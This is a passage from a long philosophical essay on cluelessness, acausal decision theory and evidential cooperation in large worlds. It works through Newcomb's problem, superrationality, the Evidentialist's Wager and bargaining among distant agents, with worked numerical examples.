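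*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* recommends relying less on any single calculation. An investor with strong opinions about which shares will rise may still do better with a simple index fund. Likewise, a donor who finds an opportunity that looks millions of times better than any other should suspect a mistake. The essay contrasts malaria medicine in Nigeria with a grant for lawyers to draft a treaty on conflict in space. A single expected value calculation could favour the lawyers just because the future is so large. A donor who also considers the evidence, the lawyers' influence and their track record might well choose the medicine. She could still support work on existential risk that is backed by good evidence.

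This is sensible advice about errors in a calculation, but it helps less with cluelessness. A donor to a malaria programme gets good feedback on how many children survive, but almost none on how their survival affects the world ten thousand years later.

That gap leads to the most common defence of longtermism against these worries, that they would paralyse every impartial choice. Bednets change population growth, economic development and politics, and through them perhaps the risk of war or the pace of technology. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.025 lives omits all these effects. If the donor gives future people equal weight, she has to count them too, so the total value of bednets may also range from very bad to very good. Cluelessness would then leave her with no reason to prefer either AI safety or bednets.

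Someone could accept this and conclude that impartial people have no idea what to do. That is hard to believe when the alternative to funding bednets is to throw the money away. An impartial person could instead set aside the effects she is clueless about and act on the rest, which would favour bednets because she can be confident that they save children. She could still hold that people in the distant future matter. But she would be choosing on the basis of a tiny fraction of the lives her choice affects, and she would need to explain why her ignorance about the others entitles her to leave them out.

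## What acausal reasoning is, and why decision theorists disagree about it

So far the donor has considered only what her $100 might cause, and she may be unable to tell from that whether bednets or AI safety work does more good. Acausal reasoning adds a different kind of consideration, because if premise A3 is true, evidence about what other agents choose can be a reason for her choice even though she has no effect on them. A two-player game is the simplest test of this idea.

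### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose a machine copies the donor in every detail overnight. In the morning she and the copy sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses *c* = 1, and the other player gains *b* = 3. Suppose also that, in this example, the donor cares only about her own winnings.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
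| Donor cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Donor defects | 3 | 0 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Nothing the donor does in her room changes what happens in the other one, and defecting leaves her better off by 1 in either column of the table, so under CDT she should defect. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get nothing.

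*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. If she cooperates, she learns that the copy has very probably cooperated too. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and P(C | D) for the probability that it cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is then worth b × P(C | C) − c, and defecting is worth b × P(C | D), so EDT recommends cooperating when

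[P(C | C) − P(C | D)] × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, EDT recommends cooperating only if the difference between the two probabilities exceeds one third. If the copy matches her choice 90% of the time, it cooperates with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects, so cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 0.3. Against a stranger, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.45. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 and defecting 1.35, so EDT also recommends defecting.

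MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, write the two theories in a way that isolates the disagreement. For an act A with possible outcomes O, each of value V(O):

EDT: Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

CDT: Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that she does A, while P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that the outcome would occur if she were to do A. In most everyday decisions the two are equal.

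The classic case where they differ is *Newcomb's problem*. A player sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. She also receives an opaque box, which contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000. Players who leave the $1,000 are called "one-boxers", and those who take it are called "two-boxers". Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is the same puzzle as the prisoner's dilemma, with the other prisoner's choice serving as the prediction.

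On Lewis's figures, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time, averaged over the two possible choices, for EDT to recommend leaving the thousand. The donor's game has a smaller prize relative to its cost, so the copy would have to match her more than two thirds of the time.

#### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a 1983 magazine column in which he tried the dilemma on twenty friends. Each friend made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He asked them to maximize their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

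He hoped that they would reason as follows. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, without any contact, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reason also settles what to do in the dilemma, it settles it for all twenty players. Perfect reasoners will then either all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers the $57 from cooperation to the $19 from defection. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they rely on one another to be rational and to rely on one another in turn.

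Fourteen friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Hofstadter thought even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. Several defectors gave the causal argument that their choice could not affect anyone else's.

### Dependence through logic

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) lists functional decision theory (FDT) and some unusual versions of CDT as theories that, like EDT, recommend cooperating with a copy. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, given that every system running the same procedure produces the same output. If the donor and her copy run the same procedure, either both cooperate, which is worth 2 to her, or both defect, which is worth nothing.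 She doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence about the copy's, because the two choices are linked by the procedure they share, as two calculators' answers to the same sum are.

FDT and EDT can recommend different actions when a correlation has some other source. Oesterheld discusses an example in which a gene makes people both prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, although gum itself protects the throat.

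| Chance of dying | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew | 99% | 11% |

Most chewers have the gene, so chewers die of abscesses far more often than non-chewers. A naive user of EDT would refuse gum, since chewing would be evidence that she has the gene. FDT recommends chewing, because her genes don't run her decision procedure and would be the same whatever decision it produced. Someone who finds the naive advice absurd can therefore still follow FDT and cooperate with her copy.

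The difficulty for FDT is defining when two systems run the same procedure. Exact copies clearly do, but a human and an alien might share only some steps of an argument. FDT also needs an account of what would be true if a procedure produced an output it doesn't actually produce, which is like asking what else would be different if 507 divided by 13 were 49. EDT needs only a probability that the other agent makes the same choice, although Oesterheld concedes that nobody has a general method for working out such probabilities either.

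Under *updateless decision theories*, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned which situation she was in. If she is playing against a copy of herself, her policy determines what happens in both rooms, so she should cooperate, as FDT also implies. These theories have more unusual implications when the agent has learned something she would rather not know.

### Correlation, trade and commitment

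Writers sometimes use "acausal trade" for anything an agent does because of agents it cannot affect. This hides large differences in what the agents need to know and do.

In the game against the copy, the donor cooperates because her choice correlates with the copy's. She needs very little knowledge to do this, and doesn't have to simulate the copy or show that it has predicted her correctly. Oesterheld's proposal for cooperation among distant agents with different values also relies on correlation between choices.

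*Acausal trade* in the strict sense is an exchange between agents who have no contact, in which each acts for the other because it predicts that the other acts on the same condition. Suppose the donor could work out the entire decision procedure of an art lover in an unreachable galaxy, and found that the art lover relieves suffering exactly when she predicts that the donor will fund art. If the art lover can model the donor equally well, the donor has a reason to fund art, even if they have little else in common. But each has to predict a choice that depends on a prediction of her own choice, so they need some way to avoid an endless loop of predictions. Treutlein distinguishes this kind of trade, in which agents simulate each other to reach an agreement, from cooperation that relies on similarity.

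No human can model a particular alien she has never observed, so the plausible acausal arguments for a donor today depend on correlation. The boundary between correlation and modelling is less sharp for more sophisticated agents, because a correlation between two reasoners has to persist even after both notice it and consider exploiting it.

Ordinary causation is sometimes enough to explain *commitment*. If the donor hears about the copying machine the evening before, she can bind herself to cooperate. The copy will inherit that commitment, so even under CDT she should make it. As Oesterheld points out, this doesn't extend to agents in other parts of the universe who already exist and are not copies of her future self, because her commitment won't cause them to cooperate.

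Updateless theories extend the idea to commitments that nobody actually made. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the donor for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses her $100, so ordinary EDT and CDT both imply that she should keep the money. An updateless agent pays, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the flip.

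This affects cooperation too, because information about what others will do can remove the correlation between their choices and one's own. In a version of Hofstadter's game that Oesterheld describes, each of twenty players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells one player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should defect. If everyone hears a similar forecast and defects, each receives $5 instead of the $38 each would have received if all had cooperated. They could have secured the $38 by committing beforehand to ignore the forecasts.

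### The charge of managing the news

Causal decision theorists object that EDT recommends pursuing good news instead of good results. As Gallow describes the objection in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, EDT favours acts that indicate a good world even when they make the world worse. Suppose the copy has already pressed its button. A friend who could see which button it pressed would want the donor to defect either way. The donor knows this, and it seems odd for her to reject the advice of someone who is on her side and better informed. Lewis accepted this consequence and would defect even if he were certain that his partner would choose as he did.

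Evidentialists answer that people who cooperate with their copies get 2, while those who defect get nothing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the corresponding argument for Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers tend to end up rich, and the reply that the opaque box is already full or empty, so leaving the $1,000 behind only makes a person poorer.

The evidentialist compares the donor with people who chose differently, while the causalist compares her with herself, in the same room with the same copy, had she chosen differently. Each comparison supports the theory that uses it, which is probably why decades of examples have not settled the disagreement. Oesterheld, who finds the case against CDT stronger, cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30% favoured two-boxing and 20% one-boxing. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely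 to favour two-boxing.

#### Whether self-knowledge removes the evidence

Evidentialists have a well-known way to avoid the bad advice about gum. The gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving. A woman who notices a strong craving already has evidence that she probably has the gene, and she learns nothing more about the gene from whether she then chews. The craving *screens off* the gene from the choice. If 80% of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they chew, her chance of dying is 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 8% = 72.8% if she chews and 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 11% = 81.4% if she refuses, so chewing is now the better choice under EDT.

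Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, which Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* credits to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The defence may also remove EDT's reason to cooperate with a copy. Suppose the donor examines her motives and concludes that people with exactly these motives cooperate 70% of the time. If her own choice gives her no further evidence about the copy, then P(C | C) and P(C | D) are both 0.7, and EDT recommends defecting. Huttegger defends a modest version of this result, in which a suitable process of deliberation removes the correlation in Newcomb's problem and makes EDT agree with CDT.

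An evidentialist who wants to cooperate can reply that motives are only the starting point of deliberation. The copy shares both the donor's motives and the reasoning that turns them into a choice. The donor can know all her motives without knowing what she will conclude, just as a schoolgirl can read "507 ÷ 13" without knowing the answer. When the donor finishes deliberating, she learns something new about herself, and therefore about the copy.

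This seems right for an exact copy, as long as the donor is still undecided. It is less convincing for an agent who shares only general traits with her, such as generosity or a fondness for philosophy, because she could learn by introspection that she has those traits before she chose. Acausal arguments about distant agents therefore require those agents to share much of her reasoning as well as her temperament.

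#### Whether distant agents are similar enough

Oesterheld himself thinks superrationality matters little on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. The donor has no such evidence about the inhabitants of another galaxy, so she can learn more about their choices from her own. But they may also be far less like her than her neighbours are, which would make her choice weaker evidence of theirs.

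If she cooperates because of an argument about correlated choices, her choice also gives her no evidence about agents who have never considered that argument or who reject it. Most of Hofstadter's friends rejected the argument, even though they were clever people from overlapping circles who had read the same letter.

Evolution and training might also work against it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers placed copies of Kimi K2.6, a language model, in dilemmas where cooperating lowered a copy's own score by 1 and raised the other copy's by 2. The researchers reinforced answers that scored above their group's average. Within any group, a defector does at least as well as the average, so training rewarded defection even though every copy would have scored more if all had cooperated. After training, the model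 was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from supporting only EDT to supporting only CDT, and two changed the other way.

The researchers chose a simplified set-up that made the effect easy to observe, so the experiment shows that such a shift can happen but not how common it is. Natural selection also often favors individuals that outdo those around them. If selection has similar effects on how minds reason, agents who accept the acausal argument could be rare.

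In his answer, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of the agents in a large enough universe don't correlate with us at all on this question. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them just 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators. If the correlations are largely independent of one another, the donor can be confident that some of the billion will cooperate, which avoids the problem with Pascal's mugging. But the 1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. If the donor's decision is no evidence about what strangers do, the expected number of extra cooperators is zero, however large the universe is.

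### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic donor should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she concludes that CDT is probably correct.

Suppose someone wants to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and 1,000 distant agents have other goals. Each of them could give up one unit of what it values to produce three units of what she values, and she faces a similar choice about their goals. If she cooperates, each of the 1,000 is 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate too. She has 5% credence in evidential decision theory (EDT) and 95% in causal decision theory (CDT).

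According to EDT, cooperating is worth 1,000 × 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 299 by her own values. According to CDT, it only costs her 1. Weighting each figure by her credence gives

0.05 × 299 − 0.95 × 1 = +14.

She loses 1 by cooperating under either theory, so her expected net gain is 15 minus a certain loss of 1. She should therefore cooperate, even though she is 95% sure of a theory on which she should not. With these credences and probabilities, 67 correlated agents would be enough to justify cooperating.

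The argument needs her altruism, because the number of distant agents doesn't raise the stakes for someone who cares only about herself.

MacAskill and colleagues use a medical version of Newcomb's problem, with one dose of a cure in the first box and possibly ten in the other. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives than two-boxing according to EDT, and one fewer according to CDT. Somebody with only 1% credence in EDT would two-box if she considered this decision alone. But if 1,025 other people face the same problem, and her one-boxing makes each of them 1% more likely to one-box, she would one-box too. These people could be future inhabitants of Earth. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 future lives, and think it likely that some of those people will approach such problems as she does.

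#### Whether to hedge between theories

The calculation assumes that people should hedge when they are unsure which decision theory is correct. One argument for this uses a Newcomb problem in which the first box is empty and everyone knows it. Under CDT, one-boxing and two-boxing are then equally good, while under EDT one-boxing is worth $980,000 more. Even someone with 90% credence in CDT loses nothing by one-boxing, and it would be strange for her to ignore EDT completely.

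MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. With lives at stake, buying it seems sensible. But under EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing straight away, and the same is true of two-boxing under CDT. Buying the book makes sense only if a person should take into account her uncertainty about which theory is correct.

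This reasoning leads to a regress. If the donor is unsure about decision theories, she should presumably also be unsure about rules for handling that uncertainty, including the rule to simply follow the theory she finds most credible. Weighing those rules requires a further rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this problem has a solution, and conclude only that if people should hedge, altruists should generally follow EDT. A donor who rejects hedging can accept all the numbers in the example and still defect.

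#### Comparing the stakes

The sum also put EDT's 299 and CDT's 1 on the same scale. Moral theories are hard to compare this way because a theory about rights and a theory about welfare, for example, have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so a donor can value reducing a unit of suffering equally under both.

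This choice of scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT. To show this, the paper describes a donor who can take an opaque box that may hold $20,000 for charity, either alone or together with a certain $10,000. CDT's stakes are $10,000 and, with a 99% reliable predictor, EDT's are $9,600. The paper then adds an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces amounts half as large, and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels out hers. This lowers EDT's stakes to $4,800 and leaves CDT's unchanged.

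The example answers the charge that the scale is built to favor EDT, but MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice. They accept the implication that if enough agents' choices correlate with a decision-maker's own, EDT would decide nearly every case in which the theories disagree, however confident she is in CDT. People who already distrust arguments that multiply a small credence by an enormous number will see this as a reason to distrust the wager too.

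#### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to defect when the donor cooperates. If 500 of the 1,000 are like this and the correlations are equally strong, the evidence cancels out, leaving only the cost of cooperating. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But a bare majority of positive correlations isn't enough for a donor with 5% credence in EDT. At least 534 of the 1,000 agents must correlate positively with her before cooperating is worthwhile. If most correlate negatively, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting.

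Her uncertainty about the direction could be a more serious problem than an exact balance. Suppose that, given her evidence, the share of positively correlated agents could be anywhere from 45% to 60%. The value of cooperating then ranges from −2.5 to +2, or from about −1,500 to +3,000 with a million agents. As with the backfire risks of AI safety work, larger numbers raise the stakes but don't help her determine which option is better.

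Oesterheld gives reasons to expect mostly positive correlations. If the donor learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated after considering the argument, she would raise her estimate of how many others do. There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated a group's choices can be, since if Ann always does the opposite of Bea, and Bea always does the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always agree.

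The limit applies to groups of any size. If cooperation scores 1 and defection scores 0, the *covariance* of two agents' scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is at most 1/4. The variance of a group's total score cannot be negative, so an average member's covariances with all the others add up to at least −1/4. They can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4 in a group of n, or 250 in a group of 1,001. A typical agent's total correlation with the others can therefore be much more strongly positive than negative. The donor could still be atypical, but she would need some reason to think so.

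#### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of the donor facing the same choice. That should make the wager overwhelmingly strong, but ordinary arithmetic seems to undermine it, because the copies save infinitely many lives in the medical problem whether they all one-box or all two-box.

MacAskill and colleagues consider comparing acts by their expected value within a region around the donor, then expanding the region. One act is better than another if it has higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the region grows, the stakes under CDT stay the same, while the stakes under EDT keep growing, assuming that positive correlations outnumber negative ones. Any credence in EDT above zero, even one in a trillion, is therefore enough for EDT's recommendation to prevail once the region is large enough.

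Under this method, moving the same people to different places can reverse the ranking of two acts, even if no one's life goes better or worse. Principles that rule out such reversals leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare, and MacAskill and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid that result.

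## Cooperation with agents we can never meet

"The Evidentialist's Wager" assumes the donor knows that 1,000 distant agents with other goals could serve hers with little sacrifice. The case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) rests on the claim that people on Earth are in a similar situation. Someone can accept EDT and still doubt that claim, because it depends on how distant agents think, what they want, and whether agents who think alike tend to want the same things.

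### What the universe has to contain

ECL needs a very large universe (A1). The observable universe is probably a small fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, explains that travellers who left Earth at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies enough agents, including one with a single infinite space, so the argument doesn't need parallel worlds.

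Some of those agents must reason about cooperation as the donor does but want different things. A distant agent who shared both her reasoning and her goals would already be doing what she wants, so they would have nothing to trade. If he shared neither, she could infer nothing about his choice from her own.

Some moral realists would expect few agents of the kind ECL needs, because they think any rational agent who investigates enough will accept the same objective moral truths and so end up with the same values. Oesterheld answers that a decision theory is a method for pursuing any goals, and that agents with several different decision theories would cooperate. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decisions but have significantly different values. Their example shows that agents can agree on this and still differ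 in values, but two humans are a tiny sample of the universe's reasoners.

The agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see (A4). Only the part of a person's ethics that concerns consequences is relevant to ECL. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, while 44.1% favoured an ethics of duties or of virtue. Someone who cares only about keeping her own promises gains nothing when distant strangers keep more of theirs. But people who believe in strict moral rules usually care how much torture there is in the universe, so most of them can gain from cooperation.

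### Help that nobody repays

People often cooperate because others will notice and respond, but no distant agent will ever observe the donor's act. She cooperates because her own choice is evidence about what they choose, so she doesn't need to check on a partner. A reliable report of the partner's choice would even remove her reason to cooperate, as the postal worker's forecast did in Hofstadter's game.

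The agents she helps don't have to be able to help her, either. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who reason alike. Each can take $2 for herself or give $5 to the next person in line, and nobody knows her own position. A player's giving is evidence that the person before her gave too, so with perfect correlation, a player who gives can expect $5 from that person instead of the $2 she could have taken. With weaker correlation, giving is still better for her if it raises the probability that the person before her gave by more than 40 percentage points.

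The arrangement can fail if people learn their positions. The first person has nobody before her, so she takes the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, as does everyone after. Updateless agents would keep giving even then.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a civilization that discovers a much weaker one. Its leaders could destroy the weaker civilization and take its resources without fear of retaliation. But if civilizations mostly hide, the leaders don't know whether a stronger one will discover them later. Sparing the weaker civilization is evidence that stronger ones will be merciful too.

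An agent can safely exclude anyone who never cooperates for acausal reasons, since every cooperator knows that this exclusion won't affect her. Excluding some cooperators is risky, because if an agent looks for a rule that shuts them out to her own advantage, that is evidence that others are looking for rules that shut her out. She also can't conclude that the rational policy is for everyone to serve her values, because another agent who reasoned the same way would conclude that everyone should serve his.

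Pretending to cooperate doesn't help the donor. On Earth, a government can win credit for a treaty that achieves very little. But if the donor makes only a half-hearted effort to serve distant values, she should expect similar agents to put as little effort into serving hers.

### A compromise between two values

Suppose half of the cooperating agents hold value A, half hold value B, and the donor holds A. Each group can produce 1 unit of its own value by working only on that value, or 0.7 units of each by splitting its effort between A and B. Splitting can achieve this when effort has diminishing returns. If results grow with the square root of resources, for instance, half of a group's resources achieve about 71% of what all of them would.

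If the donor's choice is perfect evidence about both groups, she can expect everyone to compromise when she does. The two groups then produce 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 units of A. If she devotes herself to A, she can expect the A-agents to produce 1 unit of it and the B-agents none, so she does better by compromising.

Now suppose her choice is only a tenth as good evidence about B-agents as about A-agents. Their contribution counts for a tenth as much in her calculation, so compromise is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and she should devote herself to A. In general, if her choice is *r* times as good evidence about B-agents, compromise is better when

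0.7 + 0.7r > 1,

which means that r must exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

Compromise here sets back the donor's goal by much more than her own sacrifice, because other A-agents who reason as she does will also shift some of their effort from A to B. "The Evidentialist's Wager" left such agents out of its example. Suppose 3,000 more agents shared her goal, faced the same choice, and correlated with her as strongly as the original 1,000. If she cooperated, she would expect 300 more of them to give up one unit each, which would cancel the 300 units she expected from the agents with other goals.

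A larger universe doesn't solve this problem. A large number of agents can make up for weak correlations when the donor alone bears the loss. But if agents with her values bear losses too, doubling the population doubles both the gains and the losses, so r still determines which are larger.

The ratio also determines how impartial she should be between the two values. In this symmetrical example, she should value a unit of B as much as a unit of A if r is 1, and a tenth as much if r is 0.1. Oesterheld recommends weighing all cooperators' values impartially, but he acknowledges that his arguments often assume perfect correlation.

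#### Finnveden's guess

Nobody has measured r. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden tries to estimate it for two groups of longtermists, those who mainly want to bring about very good futures and those who mainly want to prevent very bad ones. The argument for helping the other group is almost the same for members of both groups, which suggests that a member's choice is similarly strong evidence about what each group will do. But her choice may be the strongest evidence about people who are especially similar to her, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity.

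Finnveden is very uncertain, but guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about what people with other values will decide as about what people who share his values will decide. He would be surprised if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) justified giving the values of random aliens a weight of more than half.

His figure averages over several possibilities, which is reasonable because the expected benefit of cooperating is proportional to r. A 10% chance that r is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 0 would support the same choice as certainty that it is 0.1.

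At a ratio of 0.1, the donor should do a favour for B only if B gains more than ten times as much value as A loses. The compromise in the example fails this test, since it produces 0.7 units of B and loses 0.3 units of A. But a smaller favour can pass. With square-root returns, an A-agent who gives 1% of her resources to B achieves 10% of what full devotion to B would, and loses only about 0.5% of what she could have achieved for A. B gains about twenty times as much as A loses, so the favour is worth doing. Finnveden therefore suggests that the two groups of longtermists should take opportunities to help each other a great deal while giving up little.

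### A bargain without negotiations

Real agents would hold many different values and would not know how common each value is. Treutlein models their situation as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each agent has a *type*, which covers its values and the options open to it. It knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the types of other agents.

In much of the model, an agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from each region of the universe. This assumption fits a total utilitarian, but not someone who wants at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere, because a second proof would add nothing to that person's utility.

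When there are many agents, each can ignore the small amount it produces itself. Write p(B | A) for the probability that an A-agent assigns to another agent being of type B, and p(A | A) for the probability that the other agent is of type A. A compromise then benefits A-agents if

p(B | A) × G > p(A | A) × L,

where G is the amount of A that each B-agent adds by compromising and L is the amount of A that each A-agent gives up. With the figures from the example, G is 0.7 and L is 0.3, so A-agents benefit if they think that more than 30% of the others are of type B. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other agents reason similarly enough can also go into these probabilities. An A-agent who expects to correlate weakly with B-agents can use a lower figure for p(B | A).

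If A-agents are certain that everyone is of type A, they have nobody to trade with. Trade is also harder if the two types have different beliefs about how common each is. Even if agents of both types start out thinking that A and B are equally common, each might treat its own existence as evidence that its type is more common. Each would then expect less help from the other and have less reason to offer any.

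Treutlein compares square-root returns with logarithmic returns, under which every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. The table applies both kinds of returns to groups A and B, with each group choosing the best split of its resources for a given r. The logarithmic columns assume that each group has a billion units of resources. The gain is the increase in A compared with full devotion.

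| r | Square root: share given to the other value | Square root: gain | Logarithmic: share given to the other value | Logarithmic: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 8% |

With square-root returns, a lower r reduces the gain because the other group's help counts for less and because each group offers less of it. With logarithmic returns, a modest share of resources achieves most of what the other group wants, so the gain falls only about as fast as r.

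Some longtermists, such as total utilitarians, may have no diminishing returns. If both groups have constant returns, an equal split produces 0.5 units of each value, and the A-agents end up with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit of A even when r is 1, which is no better than if they had devoted everything to A. Such agents can still gain if some of them are better placed to serve values other than their own, such as when one lives where art is easy to make and suffering is hard to relieve.

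#### Beliefs that support cooperation

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing her action while the others keep theirs the same. When utilities add up across regions, every distant agent therefore serves its own values. Treutlein instead uses a *dependency equilibrium*, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that allows players' actions to be correlated. It assigns probabilities to combinations of everyone's actions so that each action a player might take is the best one for her, given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation between the donor and her copy is a dependency equilibrium if each expects the other to make the same choice.

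Treutlein proves that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium and better for some. Cooperation among distant agents is therefore coherent, but the proof doesn't show that real agents have the beliefs needed to support it. The proof also allows many compromises, and agents who can't communicate would have to settle on the same one.

#### Choosing the same compromise

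Oesterheld uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to derive the weighted sum that all cooperators should maximize. The theorem needs only the modest assumption that if every cooperator likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as highly. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it even allows an agent to give all the weight to itself.

Giving everyone equal weight is hard because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten would give it ten times as much influence on the sum. Setting each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1 would fix the units, but some agents could lose by cooperating. For example, a millionaire who had to serve a beggar's values as much as his own would give up half his resources and get little in return.

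The *Nash bargaining solution* avoids the problem of units. It selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. In the table, two agents choose between three possible compromises.

| Gain for A | Gain for B | Sum of gains | Sum if B's units are multiplied by ten | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 44 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
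| 9 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Changing B's units moves the largest sum from the last compromise to the first. The change multiplies every product by ten, so the middle compromise still has the largest product. Treutlein thinks this solution could be a *focal point*, an option that agents choose because each expects the others to see it as the obvious choice.

The agents would still have to agree on what happens without a deal. In ordinary bargaining, this is whatever follows if talks fail, but these agents cannot talk. A natural baseline is for everyone to serve their own values, but Treutlein shows that this sometimes leaves no stable compromise. For example, if two agents agree to fill their regions with cities, a third who cares only about wilderness could end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Even a compromise that benefits everyone may break down if some agents would do better by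 making a separate deal among themselves.

It also matters when the agents make the deal. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each control part of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If they agree in advance to send the cakes to whoever likes the flavour more, and each flavour is equally likely, the strawberry lover expects a utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each keeps its own cake. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from the agreement and would prefer to withdraw. Updateless agents would keep to the deal, but others might try to renegotiate whenever they learned that it favoured someone else.

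### Whether agents who think alike want the same things

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He sees this as a reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences as well. If he is right, r in the example of A and B could be far below 0.43.

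The donor's deliberation shows why this might be so. When she decides whether to fund art instead of relieving suffering, she considers both the abstract argument about correlation and how much the suffering that will continue matters to her. Another agent who cares mainly about suffering will have many of the same thoughts, while an art lover will think about different losses. If the donor already has a good idea of how widely reasoners accept ECL, she may learn little more about reasoners in general from her own choice. Most of what she learns may concern agents who deliberate almost exactly as she does.

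Jim Buhler made a similar case in a June 2023 essay, which he says may not reflect his current views. He accepts that everyone should practise ECL in theory, but denies that it should change their priorities. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have encountered compatible evidence. These conditions are so demanding that even the same woman's decisions on two different days might not be linked, perhaps because she was in a different mood or heard the argument from someone else.

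If a distant agent meets the conditions, Buhler thinks this is probably because the agent and the donor have similar origins. In the same way, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are more likely to share an ancestor than to have evolved the same traits separately. Agents with similar origins are also likely to have similar values, so most of the agents linked to the donor would want what she already wants.

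Buhler treats the link between choices as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes it look more fragile. If one choice can be weak evidence about another, a difference in mood may weaken the link without breaking it. If small differences do break the link, they also break it between the donor and most people who share her values, which reduces what she loses by cooperating as well as what she gains. The objection therefore succeeds only if the link survives such differences better among agents with the same values than among agents with different values.

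Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of reasoning may be related in practice. But he thinks the relationship is very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less important, because minds with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory.

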